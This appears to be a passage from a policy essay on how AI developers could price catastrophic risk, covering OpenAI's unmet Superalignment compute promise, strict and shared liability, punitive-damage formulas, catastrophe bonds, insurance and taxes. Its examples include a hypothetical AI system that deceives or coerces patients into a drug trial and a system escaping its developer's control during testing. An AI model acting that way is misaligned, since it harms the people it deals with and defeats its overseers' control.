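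The report is good evidence of a serious disagreement, but it doesn't show that either company has overruled its safety staff, since the models were still unreleased. Keeping them internal would not settle the matter either. As Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company. The company could also use it to speed up its own research and so keep up with competitors.

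Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. This fits the race models well, because a company loses much less of its market position under a limit that binds everyone than it would by adopting the same limit alone.

### OpenAI's promised computing power

A safety budget can also fail without anybody openly cancelling it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

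Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the company's Superalignment team never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips, even though it was using far less than it had been promised. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

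OpenAI replied that summer, after five US senators asked whether it would keep the promise. It told them it would continue to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research over several years (NDTV, 2024). Altman added that the commitment covered safety efforts "across the entire company". In its letter, OpenAI said it had never meant the computing power for one team alone.

OpenAI has a point, because its original announcement said it expected many teams to contribute. But that announcement was about controlling superintelligent AI, whereas safety efforts across the company could include much more ordinary work, such as filtering a chatbot's answers. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise by using most of the computing power at the end. The reporting shows convincingly that the team set up to do the work didn't get what it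 expected, but it can't show whether the company as a whole will miss the target.

Much of the trouble came from the way OpenAI worded the promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The 20 percent was also a share of only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the new total, even if the company delivered all of it at once.

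The team had to ask for its share in quarterly budget meetings, where it competed with everyone else who wanted chips. Several of Kahn's sources said its position worsened after Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and lost his influence in the company, although one said the problems had existed from the start. A price could fail in the same way if the company didn't specify what the price covered and when the charge was due, or if it depended on one well-connected executive to defend it.

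OpenAI has since made a large sacrifice for safety of a different kind. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its frontier training and that new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power it needs. Anthropic saw no need for a pause. The 20 percent figure comes from OpenAI itself, but it suggests that a developer will give up a good deal for safety even while its main rival carries on. Monitoring may also be easier to protect than a research budget. If the company makes monitoring a condition of running a system, managers can't save the money simply by turning down a request for chips, because they have to switch the monitoring off.

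## Liability, insurance and taxes as outside support for the price

A company can cancel a price it set for itself, but not a court judgment, an insurance premium or a tax. If the government collected $20 million for each micro-unit of risk, a chief executive who scrapped the internal price would still have to budget for the tax. Carbon pricing suggests that outside charges support internal prices, since companies in countries that charge for emissions set much higher internal prices than companies elsewhere. AI developers face no such charge for catastrophic risk. The closest equivalent is the threat of lawsuits, which is weakest for the largest disasters.

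### Why a developer can't owe enough

Under American law, people harmed by an AI system generally have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that they would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that not building the system doesn't count. Courts or legislatures could remove this obstacle with strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples of activities subject to strict liability.

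Even under strict liability, the developer would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it might cause. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion in damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The table assumes a company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, that loses every lawsuit. The added risks are invented, and the last two rows value each death at $14.2 million.

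| Disaster | Harm | Added risk | Expected harm | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack as costly as Katrina | $125 billion | 100 micro-units | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Epidemic as costly as COVID-19 in the US | $16 trillion | 10 micro-units | $160 million | $17.5 million |
| Epidemic that kills 10 million people | $142 trillion | 1 micro-unit | $142 million | $1.75 million |
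| Human extinction | $116,000 trillion | 0.1 micro-units | $11.6 billion | $0 |

The company expects to pay for about a tenth of the harm it expects to cause, not counting extinction. The share falls below 0.3 percent when extinction is counted, because nobody would survive to sue.

The cap also removes the company's financial reason to make a disaster smaller. Suppose a safeguard would limit the worst epidemic to one million deaths instead of ten million. The harm would fall from $142 trillion to $14.2 trillion, but the company would lose everything either way, so the safeguard would save its owners no money.

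Even the $1.75 million in the third row may overstate the effect of liability. If the disaster would destroy the company anyway, its owners would already put that price on a micro-unit, and liability would add nothing to it.

### Charging for a catastrophe after a smaller accident

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil proposes that a court already dealing with a smaller accident should also make the company pay for the catastrophes it risked. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug, can't recruit enough patients honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, so the case reveals that it was taking a larger risk than it realised.

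Each plaintiff would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages of

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large for any court to compensate. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm from the system. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only a tenth. *E*ₐ is the average of *E*ₚ over all the injuries.

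Suppose the system added one micro-unit of extinction risk, so *N* is $116 billion, and 100 patients each lost $1 million. The system deceived 75 of them, who each have an *E*ₚ of 1. Ordinary dosing mistakes harmed the other 25, who each have an *E*ₚ of 0.2, so the average is 0.8. Each deceived patient would receive $1.45 billion and each of the others $290 million, for a total of $116 billion.

An internal price of $116 billion per micro-unit would have produced exactly the same total charge for the release. Juries would set that total using expert witnesses and tests of the model, based on what the company knew or should have known when it made the decision. A company that expected such a judgment would have a strong commercial reason to do the calculation first.

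The plan works badly if small accidents are unlikely to come before the large one. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the drug trial goes wrong. If the court divides by the harm that actually occurred, the company pays $116 billion in one case out of ten, and its expected payment is $11.6 billion, a tenth of what it should be. Dividing by the harm expected in advance corrects the expected payment but raises the bill to $1.16 trillion when the accident happens. With a 5 percent chance of an accident, the bill would be $2.32 trillion, more than the company is worth, and the company would again be judgment-proof.

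Weil accepts that liability works poorly for catastrophes that give no warning, and repeats the point in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. He also accepts that companies might learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the underlying danger, which is why the formula gives so much weight to *E*ₚ.

American law would have to change a good deal. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that never happened. The punitive damages in the example are also 1,160 times the compensation, while the Supreme Court rarely allows ten times. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

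### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes raising the limit on what victims can collect by making the other developers pay whatever the responsible company can't. Each developer's share would depend on a formula that estimates its riskiness from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers, in which guaranty funds pay claims when a member fails.

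Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each, and one of them causes a disaster that costs $3 trillion. That developer pays $1 trillion and goes bankrupt. The other four split the remaining $2 trillion in proportion to their riskiness, so a company with 40 percent of their combined riskiness owes $800 billion. That company would have had good reason to ask about its rival's safety testing, and to share any safety tool that made the rival less dangerous.

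The five together could still pay for only about 350,000 deaths at $14.2 million each, and less in practice, because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of every AI company at once. Friedman also points out that the scheme would have no effect if courts rarely find developers liable. Another weakness is that the suggested formula mostly measures company size, so a company that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe the same share as before.

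Sharing the cost could also make each company less careful. Friedman addresses this mainly by having the other companies pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. That rule also makes the responsible company lose more than its rivals, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that a large enough private liability can discourage companies from racing to deploy first.

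### Money set aside before a release

A regulator could avoid chasing a bankrupt company by requiring a deposit before the release and returning it later if nothing went wrong. Holding the deposit would also cost the company money, even if it got the deposit back. If the company pays 10 percent a year to raise money and the deposit earns 4 percent, holding $80 billion costs it $4.8 billion a year. If a regulator required $80 billion for each micro-unit, holding the deposit for a year would therefore cost the company the American public's price. The company would pay this even for extinction risk, because it pays before anyone knows the outcome.

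The regulator would have to estimate the added risk, which is difficult. Only very rich companies could afford such a deposit, which might limit the field to a few developers.

Investors buy a catastrophe bond from a company that exists only to hold their money in safe assets, and the developer pays them yearly interest, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

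AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests adapting catastrophe bonds to AI. Investors would set the coupon, and a developer with a poor score on an independent safety index would pay more. The proposal assumes that investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and demand a coupon of five to seven times that, or 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

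At $14.2 million a life, $500 million would cover about 35 deaths. AI Frontiers calls that amount a starting point and thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only about 350 deaths. The index could still improve safety if the surcharge were large enough, but a developer paying $10 million a year in total is unlikely to delay a model to save part of that.

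Defining the trigger is difficult. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A trigger based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, pays quickly, but the payout may not match the losses. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite the CrowdStrike software failure of 2024 as an example of this mismatch. Investors would also ignore extinction when they set the coupon, since they could not use their money afterwards.

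### Whether insurers can price frontier AI

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and the coverage would increase with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company could train or release a model only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford, which would give a veto to insurers, who don't profit from winning the AI race. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that this requirement depends on liability, because a company that victims can't successfully sue has nothing to insure.

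Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would regulate AI safety well. Their evidence comes from insurance against cyberattacks. For years most victims didn't have to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so badly that they doubled or tripled many premiums.

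Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, and mostly set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before. After an attack, some insurers supplied lawyers who kept the investigation's findings out of writing, which protected the customer in court but made it harder for anyone to learn from the attack.

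Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even crude premiums do some good. Economists distinguish how much of a risky activity someone does from how carefully they do it, such as how many miles a person drives and how carefully they drive them. A premium based on revenue or scale of deployment rises with activity and so discourages some of it, though it doesn't encourage care. Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable, that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and that they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as two-step login.

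Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he finished the research before joining. His point about activity is correct, but the effect could be small. If an insurer charges 0.5 percent of revenue, a developer with $60 billion in revenue pays $300 million. Buying a $50 million safeguard would not lower that premium, and a 0.5 percent charge will do little to stop the developer from selling more. The developer also pays nothing extra for a powerful model that it uses only internally, because that model brings in no revenue. Cyber insurers' profits show that premiums cover the claims, but not that customers suffer fewer attacks.

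Nuclear power is better evidence for Trout. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The estimate in the latest government report at the time was once in 20,000 years. Insurers can evidently price a rare danger with little data when their own money is at stake. But with 100 reactors running, one incident in 400 reactor-years means one every four years, so insurers would soon discover a bad estimate. They could learn this way about AI systems that damage computer networks, but not about extinction. They would never pay a claim for extinction, so they have no reason to charge for it.

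In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout recommends an insurance requirement limited to catastrophic risks. It would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would stop them from insuring only through their own subsidiaries, as large companies often do. Because no single developer would control the mutual, it could refuse a member more easily than a subsidiary can refuse its parent. The members could also jointly pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone.

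The nuclear industry has a mutual and a joint insurance pool, but its insurance doesn't cover the full harm from an accident. As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability*, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it, and the risk above that cap remains.

### Taxes on AI

A tax solves the problem that a developer bankrupted by a disaster can't pay for all the damage, because the government collects the tax beforehand. Faivre and Cen add that tax offices already know how to audit companies, that the revenue could pay for inspectors, and that the US Senate can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while many other laws need more votes.

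Catastrophic risk is hard to tax because the things governments can easily measure, electricity, computing power and revenue, are weak indicators of danger. A data centre would pay the same rate of electricity tax whether it was generating advertisements or training a model that can help design viruses. The tax might also push developers to move their computers abroad. Taxing the risk itself would require an estimate of how much risk each model adds.

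### Why optimistic developers defeat a tax

Even a fully collected tax on harm can fail if the developer honestly disagrees with the government about the danger. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer whose product may harm people who don't use it. The developer can sell to everybody at once, or run a limited trial first and then either sell to everybody or withdraw the product. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is but exposes more people to that harm.

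If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, a tax equal to the actual harm leads the developer to make the same choices the regulator would, because the developer then bears every cost it imposes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator sees a 10 percent chance of $100 billion in harm and the developer sees a 1 percent chance. The regulator expects $10 billion of harm, but the developer expects a tax bill of $1 billion. If the product would earn $4 billion, the developer releases it. Raising the tax rate tenfold would correct this developer's decision, but the regulator doesn't know how optimistic each developer is.

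Charging $10 billion in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, would stop the full release, but an optimistic developer would still run too large a trial. It expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable launch, so it values the trial more than the regulator does. The regulator could correct this by taxing optimists more, but then every developer would pretend to be a pessimist.

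If every developer faces the same tax rate, the regulator can get the size of the trial right only on average. Suppose the best trial has 10,000 users. A rate that suits the typical developer might lead a cautious one to test on 4,000 users and a very confident one to test on 30,000.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that limiting the size of the trial works better than a tax. Without a tax, every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the regulator does. If the regulator caps the trial at 10,000 users, they all choose 10,000, so the regulator doesn't have to know what any of them believes. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether to permit the full release. The limit also works when developers can't pay for all the harm. In that case, a tax on actual harm fails even if everyone agrees about the risk.

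The result depends on several assumptions. The model uses the regulator's beliefs as the standard, so an overly fearful regulator would block useful products and this would count as a success. It includes only taxes that charge the same amount for each user. A tax that confiscated all revenue whenever a developer exceeded the limit would work just as well, but it would effectively be a ban. The model also has only one developer, so it omits the race between developers.

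For catastrophic risk, the most doubtful assumption is that harm grows with the number of users and stops when the developer withdraws the product. A trial with 10,000 vetted users probably does keep an AI model away from most would-be bioterrorists. But a system that could escape its developer's control might do so during the trial or before it began. If a release can't be reversed, the theoretical model reduces to a choice between permitting and forbidding it. Staged testing is therefore much more useful against misuse than against loss of control.

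The same problem can arise inside a company, where a confident product team faces a more worried safety committee. Independent estimators already prevent the team's optimism from lowering its charge for a full release. But the committee should set the size of an early trial directly instead of relying on the price to do it.

### What exists in late 2026

The American government relies mainly on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks say it would work better than new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But there are few precedents on whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that liability suits cases where developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the danger. AI doesn't fit that description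 well, because forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of hundreds.

California's S.B. 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome the law because it will produce better data, but note that it limits penalties to $1 million for major incidents that kill more than 50 people, which is less than $20,000 a death. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. The EU's AI Act does provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision before full release.

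Several start-ups sell insurance for AI, but Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy as much as they need. Many ordinary insurers are dropping AI coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. In September, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) was still proposing the developers' mutual.

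Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan senators are considering that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Anthropic has reportedly offered a draft that would let the government act against a model only when catastrophe is imminent, a much weaker power than requiring permission before a release. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) say Anthropic's draft lets companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

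Virginia's tax on the electricity that data centres use is apparently the first of its kind in the United States, according to Faivre and Cen. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Neither tax would rise with the danger of a particular model.

A developer doesn't have to wait for any of these laws to borrow from them.

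| Mechanism | Position in late 2026 | What a company could copy now |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for catastrophes risked | Proposal | Raise a model's risk estimate after a related small accident |
| Shared liability | Proposal | Tie part of every team's bonus to serious incidents anywhere in the company |
| Deposits and catastrophe bonds | Proposals | Hold back part of the bonus for a release for several years |
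| Insurance | On sale, but too little for the largest developers | Ask outside insurers what they would charge |
| Taxes | Virginia's electricity tax, federal proposals | Charge for things it can count, such as hours of unmonitored AI work |
| Staged testing and permission | EU sandboxes, voluntary limited releases | Let the safety committee limit early users and approve wider release |

Limited release is the easiest to copy, because Anthropic already did it with Mythos in April 2026. Asking for an outside quote is also easy, and gives the company a figure that its own staff didn't produce. Suppose investors want 12 percent a year to cover a defined AI disaster, and usually demand six times their expected loss. They are then assuming a 2 percent chance of the disaster within a year, or 20,000 micro-units. If the company's own estimate is 500 micro-units, it should find out why before using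 that estimate to calculate a charge.
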